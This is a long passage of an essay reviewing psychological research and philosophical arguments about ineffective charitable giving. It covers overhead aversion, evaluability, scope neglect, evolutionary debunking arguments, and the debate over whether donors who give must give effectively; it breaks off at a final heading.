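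*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which over a third of Americans believed that a typical charity spends more than half of its donations on administration, and that charities should spend much less on it.

People object to overheads even when overheads don't affect results. Chan and Feldman described pairs of charities that saved the same number of people with the same amount of money but spent different amounts on advertising or administration. Participants gave more to the charity with lower overheads, a fairly large effect of 0.70 standard deviations.

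In another experiment, Gneezy and colleagues (2014) told some people that another donor had already covered a charity's overheads. More of them gave, and they gave more in total, than people in a control group or people encouraged to donate in other ways. A large replication project by Camerer and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

Some of this could come from a false belief that a charity with lower overheads must help more people. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chan and Feldman also offered participants two charities that were equally effective and spent the same amount on overheads, and participants preferred the one whose overheads were paid by another donor, by 0.60 standard deviations. They seem to have wanted their own money to reach the people in need directly, even if the total good was the same. Economists call the satisfaction a person gets from giving,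 whatever it achieves, a "warm glow", and paying an administrator's salary may produce less of it.

### One charity at a time

Donors also find overheads easier to judge than results. Most people would think 60 per cent is a lot to spend on administration, but far fewer know whether saving five lives for $1,000 is good or bad.

The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee used two second-hand music dictionaries to show that people's preferences can change when they compare options. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was in good condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, because anyone can see that a torn cover is bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both could compare the number of entries, and they offered more for the larger one. Psychologists use the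 term "separate evaluation" for judging one option alone and "joint evaluation" for judging two or more side by side.

Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether people give differently when they see one charity than when they can compare two. The first charity spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The second had lower overheads but saved fewer than half as many lives. The 94 participants imagined donating up to $500. Those who saw only one charity offered an average of $156 if it was the first and $254 if it was the second. Those who saw both offered an average of $310 to the first and $102 to the second.

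A second experiment, with 201 participants, used four charities. Some people saw one of them alone. Others saw charity A, B or C beside charity D, which saved the fewest lives:

| Charity | Overheads | Lives saved per $1,000 | Average gift when seen alone | Average gift when seen beside D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5 | $284 | $358, with $60 to D |
| B | 30% | 5 | $192 | $294, with $143 to D |
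| C | 90% | 5 | $117 | $241, with $161 to D |
| D | 5% | 2 | $316 | |

People who saw one charity at a time gave less as overheads rose, and gave no more for five lives than for two. When people saw charities in pairs, the one that saved more lives received more money in each pair, but overheads still mattered. Charity C saved two and a half times as many lives as charity D but received only one and a half times as much money, and the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance.

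Separate evaluation may also explain some of the evidence for scope neglect, the tendency to value help about the same no matter how many it reaches. In the best-known study, by Desvousges and colleagues (1992), people said they would pay about the same to protect 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

People may care about numbers even if their answers in the study don't reflect it. Someone who reads about a single number, such as 20,000 birds, has nothing to compare it with and may state what they would pay to help birds in general. The study also asked about hypothetical payments, and people might treat numbers of children differently from numbers of birds. *The puzzle and challenge*, an online review of research on ineffective giving, warns that the evidence for scope neglect comes largely from small experiments outside charitable giving, whose results may reflect chance or selective publication.

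Some experiments involving appeals for human victims had similar results. The Americans who read about sick children offered about the same to save eight as to save one. The drug cost $500,000 in both cases, so a dollar would have done eight times as much good for the group. The $5 limit makes this result less reliable, but it hardly suggests that people take numbers properly into account.

A related claim has replicated less well. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000, as though the proportion mattered more than the number. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the first of the original studies in *Numbing or sensitization?* and found effects in the opposite direction.

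Comparing charities side by side helps most when they work on the same problem. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues described their charities only by overheads and lives saved, so participants could not choose by cause. In Berman and colleagues' experiments, people who could compare ratings across different causes often chose a cause they liked over the best-rated one. Outside experiments, donors also tend to see appeals one at a time. For example, the Boston donor reads that a wish costs $12,500, but not what else the money could buy.

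### Which findings hold up

The findings vary widely in how well they have survived further testing:

| Finding | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid charities with high overheads | Firm | Large replications succeeded |
| People favour recipients in their own country | Firm | A large replication succeeded, and other experiments agree |
| People split gifts between better and worse charities | Firm | A large replication succeeded |
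| The public thinks the best charities are only slightly better than average | Firm | Surveys in several countries agree, though the size of the error is uncertain |
| People treat the choice of charity as a matter of taste | Firm | Several experiments agree, though one team ran them and most choices were hypothetical |
| Seeing charities side by side makes people give more weight to results | Firm | The pattern appeared repeatedly, though in small samples |
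| People give about the same however many they help | Weakened | The bird study is a poor guide to giving, and separate evaluation explains part of the effect |
| People care more about the proportion saved than the number | Weakened | A replication of one study found the opposite |
| People give more to a named victim | Failed | Two replications found nothing, and the largest experiments found almost no effect |

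Baby Jessica is therefore one of the weakest examples writers use to show that intuition is unreliable, and the factual side of the second premise doesn't depend on it. Intuition could track what charities achieve only if donors responded to results or to something correlated with them. Donors who see one charity at a time can't easily judge its results, so they look at things like overheads and location. Overheads are a poor guide to effectiveness, and for donors in rich countries, favouring charities close to home usually leads to a worse choice.

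## Whether these intuitions are mistakes

The Boston donor could accept all these findings and still deny that paying for the wish is a mistake, because the donor cares more about a sick four-year-old in Massachusetts than about strangers abroad. Effective altruists often respond by asking where such feelings come from.

Their answer leads to a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Someone who expects a horse to win because they like its name should become less confident once they notice the reason, although the horse may still win. Applied to charity, the argument has three steps:

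1. People's intuitions about giving arose from reputation, reciprocity and life in small groups.
2. These causes do not track how much good a gift does.
3. The intuitions are therefore poor guides to how much good a gift does.

### Reputation and sacrifice

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote a popular version of the argument in *The Moral Instinct* (2008), which asks readers whether Mother Teresa, Bill Gates or Norman Borlaug is the most admirable. Most people choose Mother Teresa, and many have never heard of Borlaug, an agronomist whose work on crops reputedly saved a billion lives. Gates calculated that his fortune would relieve the most misery by fighting diseases such as malaria. According to Pinker, Mother Teresa's missions had plenty of money but gave patients few painkillers and dangerously primitive care. He compares the usual ranking to an optical illusion, arguing that an aura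 of saintliness distracts people from the good each person did.

Pinker's explanation begins with the biologist Robert Trivers, who showed that helping non-relatives can evolve when the recipient gains more than the giver loses and later returns the favour. People then look for generous partners, so a reputation for generosity becomes valuable, and a visible sacrifice is good evidence of generosity whether or not it helps anyone. In a 2021 interview with the *Harvard Political Review*, Pinker gave the example of a highly educated person volunteering in a soup kitchen. If that person earns $200 an hour and kitchen staff cost $20, donating an hour's pay would buy ten hours of help, but serving the soup in person looks more generous.

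*An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (Burum, Nowak and Hoffman, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory, the study of which behaviours spread when the payoff of each depends on what other people do, to explain why people give, but ineffectively. On its account, people give partly because others reward them for it, but the rewards tend to depend on behaviour that is clearly defined and easy to observe. For example, everyone in an office can see who gave to a collection, but hardly anyone knows how much good the money did.

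Suppose, for example, that a gift costs the donor 10 units, the esteem it earns is worth 15, and finding the best charity takes effort worth 2. Giving without comparing charities leaves the donor 5 units better off, comparing them first leaves the donor 3 better off, and giving nothing leaves them where they started. Giving without comparing would therefore spread, whether people inherit the habit or copy it from successful neighbours. Comparing would spread instead only if a more effective gift earned more than 2 extra units of esteem.

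Burum, Nowak and Hoffman tested the account in five experiments. Donors paid more attention to effectiveness when they were helping themselves or their families, and people who rewarded donors ignored it. The result for families counts against a simpler explanation. If donors ignored effectiveness only because they were bad with numbers or overcome by emotion, they should ignore it just as much when their own children need help.

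### Whether esteem ignores results

Other experiments suggest that esteem responds to results, but weakly. Nemirow (2022), in *The Sacrifice Halo*, asked people to judge volunteers who had worked different numbers of hours and fed different numbers of families. Both numbers affected how much people admired the volunteers. In another study, participants judged candidates for "Recycler of the Month" and "Employee of the Month". Spending more time on the task raised the volunteers' ratings but not the employees'. Being less efficient made employees seem less competent, but not volunteers.

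Nemirow also found that people praised donors for choosing an effective charity only when they saw effective and ineffective donors side by side. A donor who had considered a more effective option and rejected it earned less esteem. Observers, like donors, can evidently take results into account, but they rarely have another charity's results for comparison. This supports a milder version of the model, in which effectiveness earns little esteem because people seldom see it. The incentives could therefore change if information about results became common.

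People sometimes esteem donors for reasons unrelated to how much good their gifts do. De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found in *Maimonides' Ladder* that people judged a gift more charitable when neither the donor nor the beneficiary knew who the other was than when the donor knew the beneficiary's identity, although the money could do the same good either way. The judgment makes more sense as an assessment of the donor's character, which matters to anyone choosing a partner.

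The debunking argument cites reputation and reciprocity, but its list of causes is probably incomplete. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* reports that participants gave more to charities for newborns than to charities for adults. They even gave less to adults who would die without rescue than to children who needed long-term care. Newborns can't return a favour, so the paper attributes this generosity to an ancient instinct to care for helpless infants. But this instinct doesn't make intuition a better guide to results, since it led participants to give less to people who would otherwise die.

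These experiments show how esteem and sympathy work now, but they cannot show what happened to our ancestors. The present-day evidence may be enough to judge whether donors' intuitions are reliable. If donors learn what counts as a good gift from other people's approval, and that approval mostly ignores results, their intuitions will be unreliable regardless of our evolutionary history.

### Old intuitions and new choices

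These causes do partly track how much good a gift does. Reciprocal helping evolves only if favours help the recipient more than they burden the giver, and Pinker notes that sympathy is strongest towards people in need, whom a favour helps most. Early humans could do nothing for people several valleys away, so helping whoever was in visible distress, such as a neighbour's child drowning in a river, was probably quite an efficient way to do good.

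Modern donors have choices that nobody had then. They can pay for nets on another continent, and some charities they could choose do ten times as much good as others. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist who co-wrote the review of ineffective giving, explains in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) why intuition should do badly here. Gut reactions can be reliable if evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error, but it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked well on an unfamiliar problem. Charity seems to be this kind of problem, because donors get almost no feedback. They don't meet the children their nets saved or hear from the people a useless charity failed to help.

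With this correction, the conclusion that intuition is a poor guide to results is well supported, and the experiments on donors support it even without an evolutionary theory. The theory adds an answer to donors who trust their gut because they think it reflects benefits that evaluators miss. If the feeling comes from closeness or the prospect of approval, there is little reason to expect it to reflect such benefits. Evaluators may still have missed some, but the donor would need other evidence of that.

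### Unger, Singer and Greene on distant strangers

The Boston donor may think that the four-year-old living nearby is a reason in itself, without claiming that their feelings are a guide to results. Several philosophers have tried to debunk this kind of reason too, which is more ambitious.

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger compares two cases. In one, the driver of a vintage car finds an injured man beside a country road. The man will lose his leg unless he gets to a hospital, but his blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to the leather seats, so the driver leaves him there. In the other, someone receives an appeal from UNICEF, understands that a $100 cheque would prevent the deaths of more than thirty children, and throws it away. Most people condemn the driver much more harshly, even though helping would have cost him fifty times as much and saved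 only a leg.

The envelope example greatly understates the cost of saving a life. GiveWell's average for nets is $5,500 per life saved, so $100 pays for about a fiftieth of a life. But the comparison still holds, because the $5,000 that people expect the driver to sacrifice for a stranger's leg is nearly enough to save a child's life.

Unger argues that none of the differences between the cases, such as how near the victim is or how directly the helper learns of the need, matters enough to justify judging them differently. He concludes that people's reactions to the envelope come from distorting habits of thought rather than from their deeper values. One such habit is feeling that helping a few people is futile when millions will remain in need. *Pseudoinefficacy* takes its title from psychologists' name for a similar effect, an illusion of ineffectiveness that leads people to withhold help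 they could give.

Greene proposed an evolutionary explanation of such cases in *From Neural 'Is' to Moral 'Ought'* (2003). Our ancestors could save people standing in front of them but could not save strangers on the other side of the world at a modest cost. People therefore react strongly to the man by the road and hardly at all to the envelope. On this view, the difference in feeling reflects a limit on what our ancestors could do and doesn't show that distant people matter less.

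In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer makes the general argument using research on runaway trolleys. Most people would pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Pinker recounts that when Greene and other researchers scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, dilemmas about killing someone with bare hands activated areas associated with emotion, while dilemmas like the lever mainly activated an area associated with calculation. Singer points out that for most of human history people could kill only at close range, so they evolved a horror of doing so. But he sees no moral difference between killing by a method that is a million years old and killing by one that is two hundred years old. He concludes that people should trust reasoning over reactions with this kind of history.

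### Kamm's two ponds

The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that comparisons like Unger's change too many things at once. The man by the road is closer than the children in the UNICEF appeal, but the two cases also differ in how many people need help and how many others could provide it. In *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?* (2000), Kamm tries to vary distance alone.

Kamm imagines a traveller in a foreign country who walks past a pond where many children are drowning. Only the traveller can help, and only by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop one child out. In a second version, the pond is in a distant part of the same country, but the traveller is still the only person who knows and can help, and $500 will still save one child. Kamm thinks the traveller has a stronger duty to pay when the pond is near. She adds that one pair of cases in which distance makes no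 difference would not prove that it never matters, since a factor can matter in some circumstances and not in others.

The obvious reply is that the debunking argument predicts Kamm's reaction. If evolution made people respond more strongly to nearby victims, they will do so in matched cases too, and the reaction is not independent evidence that distance matters. It is also unclear how many people share Kamm's reaction. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene describes an experiment with Jay Musen about a typhoon in a poor country. When the potential donor was there, 68 per cent of participants thought there was an obligation to help. When the donor was at home and saw the same scenes through a friend's phone, 34 per cent did. But Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann, in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), found no effect of distance in five experiments after separating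 it from things like group membership and how directly people learned of the need.

Even if Kamm is right, the argument gives the Boston donor little support. Both of Kamm's ponds are abroad, so the nearby child's claim depends on where the traveller is standing, not on nationality. A donor reading a fact sheet is not standing beside the four-year-old. Kamm's two children also face the same danger, while the wish would not save the four-year-old's life. Someone can have a stronger duty to one nearby child and still have a real duty to distant ones.

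### Berker's objection

The philosopher Selim Berker attacks the debunking argument itself in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He writes about research on trolleys, but his objection applies equally to charity. The best form of the argument, he thinks, starts with scientific evidence that an intuition responds to some factor, such as physical closeness. Its next premise is that the factor is morally irrelevant, and its conclusion is that people should ignore the intuition. The second premise is a moral claim that no brain scan or evolutionary model supports. People who already accept it can dismiss the intuition without any science, and the argument gives others no reason to change their minds.

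Greene replies that the science still contributes something, because people often don't know what their judgments respond to. Jurors may sincerely believe they are considering only the evidence, until statistics show that their verdicts vary with the defendant's race. They already agreed that race was irrelevant, so learning this about themselves gives them a reason to distrust their verdicts.

This reply works only where people share the moral premise. Donors who feel the same about saving one child and saving eight usually agree that the number of children matters, so they are like the jurors. A donor who openly favours children in Massachusetts already knows that their choice depends on where the child lives, and thinks that is relevant. Telling them that the preference evolved in small groups doesn't show that they are wrong.

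The origin of a feeling doesn't settle whether acting on it is right. Natural selection also explains why parents love their children, and few people think that is a reason for them to stop. Pinker makes the related point that a mother who stays up all night with a sick child is not being selfish, though genes that spread by helping relatives may explain her tenderness.

### The intuition at the pond

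Singer faces a further difficulty because his argument for giving begins with an intuition. The drowning child is close, visible and in immediate danger, so it is the kind of victim evolution prepared people to help. If an evolutionary explanation discredits people's indifference to the UNICEF envelope, it seems also to discredit their urge to wade into the pond. A reader could then make their views consistent by deciding that they owe nothing to either child.

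Singer answers in *Ethics and Intuitions* that some moral judgments have a more rational basis, such as the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer develop this answer in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They argue that natural selection favours concern for oneself, one's relatives and one's group, so it does not directly explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, and that reason is a more likely source. Evolution may still have produced that belief indirectly. Someone who wants allies has an incentive to sound impartial, and Pinker's account of reputation suggests that sincerely believing in impartiality may be the best way to do so.

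Pinker offers a different foundation. A person who asks others for help can't expect them to listen if the only reason is "because I'm me", so moral argument pushes people towards rules that apply to everyone. This rules out special treatment for oneself, but it doesn't obviously rule out partiality, since "everyone may give extra help to their own children" is also such a rule. In a 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, Pinker calls it awkward to insist that some lives are more valuable than others. A partial donor can agree, and say only that each person has stronger reasons to help those they have ties to.

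Alternatively, evolution may have affected people's motives more than their judgments. Lam argues in *Nature loves a hypocrite* that humans evolved to recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. That would fit the participants who thought an African charity did more good but still recommended a local one. Their judgment about results could be sound, in which case only their preference for the local charity would need explaining.

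The simplest defence of the judgment that we must save a child drowning in a pond is that people stand by it after learning how it might have evolved. But parents also stand by their love for their own children, so the same defence supports some partiality as well as the duty to rescue. The argument for measured giving doesn't depend on the pond case. Its moral premise is only about doing more good at no extra cost, which a person can accept without thinking that anyone has a duty to give.

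### Scope neglect and partiality

Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, note that most people think it better to save two lives than one, other things being equal. Schubert and Caviola also believe that donors in rich countries should help people in distant poor countries before their compatriots if this does more good, but recognise that not everyone agrees. Scope neglect conflicts with the first view, while partiality conflicts only with the second.

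A donor might receive appeals from two refugee camps with cholera outbreaks, both in the same distant country, and have no ties to anyone in either. The same donation would provide clean water that saves 450 people in one camp or 4,500 in the other. The donor reads the appeals on different days, feels equally moved by both, and gives to the smaller camp because its appeal arrived first. If the donor would have chosen the larger camp on seeing the appeals together, the original choice was a mistake by the donor's own standards, and showing this doesn't require a controversial moral theory.

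Now suppose that the smaller camp shelters hurricane survivors in the donor's own country. The donor compares the numbers and still chooses to help the 450. They haven't overlooked anything, so repeating that 4,500 is more than 450 doesn't show that their choice is a mistake. To show that, someone would need to argue that compatriots have no special claim, or not one this strong, and the example doesn't include such an argument.

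Experiments fit this distinction. People pay more attention to how many lives each charity saves when they see charities side by side, but when they divide money between children at home and abroad, they still favour those at home, even though they can compare the two directly. Schubert and Caviola also treat willingness to help distant people and willingness to choose effective ways of helping as separate traits, and report that few people are strongly drawn to both. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* similarly separates "altruistic equity" from "altruistic effectiveness". Someone who sends $50 to whichever foreign disaster is in the news may be willing to help distant people without looking for the most effective way to do it, while a donor who searches for the best children's charity in Massachusetts may care about effectiveness but only want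 to help people nearby.

Whether some other habits are mistakes depends on what the donor wants. Choosing the charity with the lowest overheads is a mistake if the donor thinks it will help more people. A donor who only wants their own dollar to buy the medicine isn't making that mistake, but they would have to defend caring about which dollar buys it when the patients get the same amount either way. That preference seems much harder to defend than loyalty to a neighbour.

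A preference isn't right just because people stand by it on reflection. Pinker points out that people once shuddered at sharing a water fountain with someone of another race, and many of them would have defended the feeling. Partiality towards family, neighbours or compatriots may be far more defensible, but the case for it, like the case against it, has to rest on moral argument.

Donors who favor their compatriots also have to take numbers seriously. In the example of the two camps, the donor's choice makes sense only if each compatriot counts for more than ten foreigners. If the Boston donor counts a child in Massachusetts ten times as much as a child abroad, the wish would still have to be worth about 24 extra years of full health, instead of 240, to match the nets.

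## Whether a donor who gives must give effectively

Most people think the Boston donor was free to keep the $12,500. It seems to follow that the donor was equally free to give it to any charity that does some good and no harm. Pummer reports in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that he raised this view with at least three hundred people and that about half found it plausible. If the view is right, it seems to cast doubt on the fourth premise of the argument for measured giving, that a donor has strong reason to do more good when it costs no more. If donors are permitted to do no good at all with their money, they hardly seem to need to justify doing only a little.

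### Two lakes

Pummer first argued against this view in a 2014 blog post, *Optional whether to give, therefore optional where to give?* In his example, one person is drowning in West Lake and a hundred are drowning in East Lake, close by. A distant traveller can reach the lakes for $200 and then launch a boat on either one, but not both. Pummer assumes for the sake of argument that $200 is a large enough sacrifice for the traveller to be allowed to stay away, but he holds that anyone who makes the trip must save the hundred.

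This traveller pays first and chooses later, while donors usually do both at once. Pummer therefore moves the lakes a hundred miles apart and puts the traveller halfway between them. For $200, the traveller can go west and save one person or go east and save a hundred. Pummer thinks the traveller may still stay put, but has a conditional obligation to go east if they set out at all.

On this account, helping is optional because of the sacrifice it requires. The traveller may decline to go anywhere because the trip costs $200, but that can't justify going west, since going east costs the same. Pummer's 2016 article makes the same point with a larger sacrifice. One runaway train is heading for one stranger and another for a hundred strangers, and a bystander can stop either train by sacrificing an arm. Nobody has to give up an arm for strangers. But Pummer considers it a serious moral failing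 to give one up to save the one person when the same sacrifice would have saved the hundred.

A donor might answer that people can do what they like with their own money. Pummer imagines someone who enjoys helping so much that giving away $1,000 to save a life would be no loss to them overall. It would surely be wrong for that person to refuse, even though the money is theirs. If ownership doesn't excuse letting someone die when helping would be no loss to the owner overall, it is hard to see how it could excuse saving one person instead of a hundred when both cost the same.

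Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, draw two general principles from rescues like these. Under Costless Good, it is wrong to bear a cost for the sake of some good when bearing the same cost would achieve a greater good. Under Costless Aid, people have a claim to help if they are badly off enough and the help would benefit them enough, and it is wrong to bear a cost to meet one set of claims when the same cost would meet a weightier set. Costless Aid is narrower because it applies only when people in serious need stand to gain, whereas Costless Good would also apply to a choice between two museums.

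### The All or Nothing Problem

Both principles have an awkward consequence, which the philosopher Joe Horton named the All or Nothing Problem. In Horton's example, as Pummer (2019) describes it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, two children are about to die. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice. Three claims seem to follow:

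1. The bystander may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both costs no more.
3. A bystander who is not going to save both children ought therefore to save neither.

The third claim follows from the first two if people should always prefer a permissible act to a wrong one. In the Boston case, this claim would mean that a donor who will never give to the nets ought to keep the $12,500 and let the four-year-old go without the wish.

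McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, gives a harsher example. A racist can make a great personal sacrifice to save a white person, or make the same sacrifice to save both that person and a black person, but is unwilling to save anyone black. The reasoning implies that the racist must let both die. McMahan finds this impossible to believe, since the white victim would die because of the racist's attitudes.

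Horton's solution is to reject the first claim for anyone willing to make the sacrifice. A bystander who would give up both arms to save one child can't cite that loss as a reason not to save two. That bystander ought to save both or, failing that, one. A donor willing to part with $12,500 would likewise be obliged to give it where it does the most good, unless they had an adequate personal reason to favour another charity.

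Pummer objects that this implies nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond duty, because their willingness to make it already makes it a duty. Pummer also objects that it treats similar people differently. Suppose two bystanders face this choice and both keep their arms. One was willing to help but also willing not to, while the other never considered helping. On Horton's account, only the first has done wrong, so the more selfish person has less demanding duties.

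Pummer accepts the first two claims but rejects the step to the third. In another example, someone can save a hundred children by pressing a button, but whoever presses it will fall into a pit of burning coals. A second button does the same and also saves another child's foot. Nobody has to press either button, but pressing the first is wrong because a child needlessly loses a foot. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that they must let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that an act can be wrong and still be permissible on the condition that the person isn't going to do the best thing. Likewise, a donor ought to fund the nets or keep the money, but if they aren't going to fund the nets, they may pay for the wish.

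This rule is hard to accept when the next best act requires a great sacrifice. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer use a case from Frances Kamm about someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. They can keep the promise, break it to stay at home, or break it to save a stranger's life and lose their own legs in doing so. Staying at home is wrong, and saving the stranger is the best alternative to lunch. Pummer's earlier rule would therefore require anyone who skips lunch to save the stranger and lose their legs.

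Muñoz and Pummer avoid this by separating two kinds of reason. A requiring reason, such as a stranger's need, counts towards making an act a duty. A justifying reason, such as avoiding a personal sacrifice, only counts towards making an act permissible. An act is permissible if, for each alternative, the justifying reasons for the act outweigh the requiring reasons for the alternative. If someone is not going to do the best thing, the same test applied to the remaining options shows which of them are permissible.

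The test gives these results for the Boston donor, assuming the donor has no special attachment to the wish:

- Keeping the money does less good than the nets, but saving $12,500 can justify it.
- The wish does less good than the nets and costs the same, so nothing justifies it and it is wrong.
- If the donor has ruled out the nets, only the wish and keeping the money remain. The wish is then permissible because it does more good, and keeping the money is permissible because it costs less.

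This seems the best of the three solutions. It lets someone criticise the donor's choice without implying that the donor should have kept the money.

Telling donors that it is wrong to choose a less effective charity might still lead some to stop giving. Pummer replies that this wouldn't make the claim false, and that the effect could be good overall even if many people stopped. Suppose a hundred donors give equal amounts to ordinary charities, and another charity does ten times as much good per dollar. If eleven donors switched to it and the other eighty-nine stopped giving, the total good would rise by a tenth, though nobody has shown how donors would react.

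### Whether the donor has already paid

McMahan supports effective altruism but doubts that rescue cases can show that donors have a conditional obligation. His main example is Leona Helmsley, an American billionaire who left most of her fortune to a trust whose first stated purpose was to care for dogs. She had deleted a clause about medical care for poor people. The money could have saved a great many human lives. McMahan thinks that most of a fortune that size wasn't morally hers to dispose of, but asks what she could do with the part that was.

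The philosopher Shelly Kagan described someone who enters a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird, but can carry only one because the other hand must clear the way out. Even if nobody was obliged to risk going in, coming out with the bird is clearly wrong. McMahan agrees, and explains that a rescuer who is already inside has taken the risk and can now save the child without further sacrifice. A special love of birds doesn't change this, because the loss of the bird is too small to justify letting a child die.

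McMahan then puts the child near one door and the bird near another, with no time to use both. A bird lover runs in through the bird's door. At no point could this rescuer have saved the child without making a further sacrifice, so the explanation of why saving the bird was wrong no longer applies. Helmsley was in the same position, and so are most donors, who choose a charity before they part with the money. Donors who prefer the less effective charity also make a further sacrifice if they give to the more effective one.

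But Pummer's second pair of lakes has the same structure as the building with two doors, and going west still seems wrong. McMahan admits finding it counterintuitive that the rescuer may use the bird's door. He also dislikes other implications of the argument. It suggests that if someone could rescue a person in either of two ways, both beyond the call of duty and requiring the same sacrifice, they may choose the way that injures the person over the way that doesn't.

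Some donors put money into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, and decide later which charities to support. On McMahan's explanation, these donors have a duty to choose well that people who write cheques do not have. It is hard to believe that this duty depends on the type of account.

McMahan tentatively suggests that some acts are wrong without being impermissible. Such an act is wrong because another ought to be done instead, but it is still better than some permissible act, such as doing nothing. McMahan isn't confident that this is coherent, and thinks it fits the building with two doors less well than it fits Kagan's original case. If it does apply to charity, the donor who chose the wish over the nets did something wrong but permissible, and perhaps not even blameworthy.

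### Claims and favours

Pummer and Horton both deny that people must always do as much good as they can. In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, the philosopher Thomas Sinclair (2018) makes the more general objection that they still treat doing the most good as the default, and allow people to depart from it only with an excuse, usually the personal sacrifice involved. Someone who thinks morality consists of duties that people owe to one another has no reason to accept that default.

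Everyday favours support Sinclair's view. If a retired builder spends an afternoon mending one neighbour's fence when the same time would have been enough to mend two other neighbours' fences, few people would say the builder did anything wrong. The builder didn't owe any of the neighbours an afternoon's work, and so had no duty to divide it efficiently. Costless Good implies that the builder did act wrongly if mending the two fences would have done more good for the same effort.

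Sinclair thinks rescue cases are different because people in danger may have a claim to be saved. An argument about charity might be based on such claims, but Sinclair expects it to prove much less. It would apply only to gifts that meet claims, and it would depend on the disputable premise that individuals have extensive duties to rescue strangers. When claims conflict, it might not even require donors to help the larger number.

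Costless Aid makes an argument of this kind, and it handles the builder case well. Neighbours with broken fences are not badly off, but a child at risk of dying from malaria is. The remaining dispute is whether that child has a claim on a particular donor in Boston. A defender of Costless Aid can point out that a stranger on a railway track seems to have some claim on any passer-by, and still has it when the passer-by would lose an arm by helping and so may justifiably refuse. Sinclair can answer that millions of people could help the child and that none of them is in the passer-by's position.

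This part of the debate remains open. Pummer later wrote a book, *The Rules of Rescue*, defending effective altruism while trying to avoid controversial claims about moral theory. In *Effective altruism and requiring reasons to help others*, Sinclair (2024) doubts that this strategy succeeds.

### Whether numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek would reject Pummer's verdict even about the lakes. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagines a limited supply of a drug. One person needs all of it to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an equal chance. Each death is a terrible loss to the person who dies, but nobody suffers five deaths, so Taurek doesn't think the five losses add up to something worse. Taurek also notes that most people would allow the drug's owner to save the one if that person were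 a friend. This would be odd if there were a duty to save the five, since liking someone is not usually enough to cancel a duty.

Taurek's view doesn't affect Horton's case of the two children, because someone who saves both leaves nobody worse off than if they had saved one. But most choices between charities are more like the case of the lakes. The nets and the wish help different children, so at least one child misses out whichever the donor chooses.

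Pummer cites survey evidence that the overwhelming majority of people disagree with Taurek and think one should save the larger number. Taurek's view also seems to recommend tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a million. And numbers can matter to each individual, even if losses to different people don't add up. Suppose two charities want to work in the same district, and one would prevent two deaths for every thousand children and the other four. Nobody knows which children would be saved, so every child has a better chance of survival with the second charity. This argument fails when the charities work in different places, because the children of one district gain nothing from a better programme in another.

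### Recipients nobody can name

A donor to a malaria charity can't see who will die without help, as a rescuer usually can. On GiveWell's figures for Nigeria, $12,500 would protect about 480 young children who would otherwise have no net, and would reduce each child's risk of dying by slightly less than half a percentage point. About two of them would live because of the gift. If the strength of a claim depends on how much a person can expect to gain, each of the 480 has only a weak claim, while the four-year-old is certain to get the wish. A donor who thinks different people's claims can't be added together could then prefer to fund the wish.

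That puts too much weight on ignorance. Suppose doctors learn that two of their 480 patients have swallowed a deadly poison, but not which two. They have about as much reason to give everyone a safe antidote as they would to treat two patients they could identify. Two people will die if they do nothing, and not knowing which two doesn't make those deaths less bad.

Other differences between charity and rescue matter more. A rescuer at the lakes compares lives with lives, whereas a donor may have to compare lives with education or animal welfare. Pummer accepts that there may be no single best charity, only a group of very good ones that nobody can rank against each other. The duty would then be to choose from that group. Aid can also harm bystanders, for instance by enriching a warlord, though in *Risky Giving* Pummer considers this risk relatively small for the Against Malaria Foundation.

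The most important practical difference is that many donors care about a particular charity. Pummer counts this as part of the cost of switching, because his definition of cost includes losses to a person's projects, concerns and relationships as well as their well-being. If giving up a beloved cause is a real loss, giving to the better charity requires a greater sacrifice, and the simplest form of Pummer's argument doesn't apply.

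### A charity for the same disease

Suppose a donor wants to fight a disease and has $1,000 to give. One charity could cure ten patients with the money and another could cure fifty. The donor has no tie to either charity and knows the figures.

This is the easiest case for Pummer, because both charities serve the cause the donor cares about and switching between them requires no extra sacrifice. Pummer's weakest principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative if the alternative requires no greater sacrifice and everything else is equal. By that standard, the donor must either give to the second charity or keep the money. Horton would say that the donor's willingness to give rules out keeping the money.

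Someone who rejects these principles can still criticise the choice, because the donor's own aim is to cure people of the disease and the first charity cures only a fifth as many. A follower of Taurek might reply that the ten patients are different people from the fifty. But a donor who gives to reduce the number of people with the disease already cares how many are cured.

### The local library

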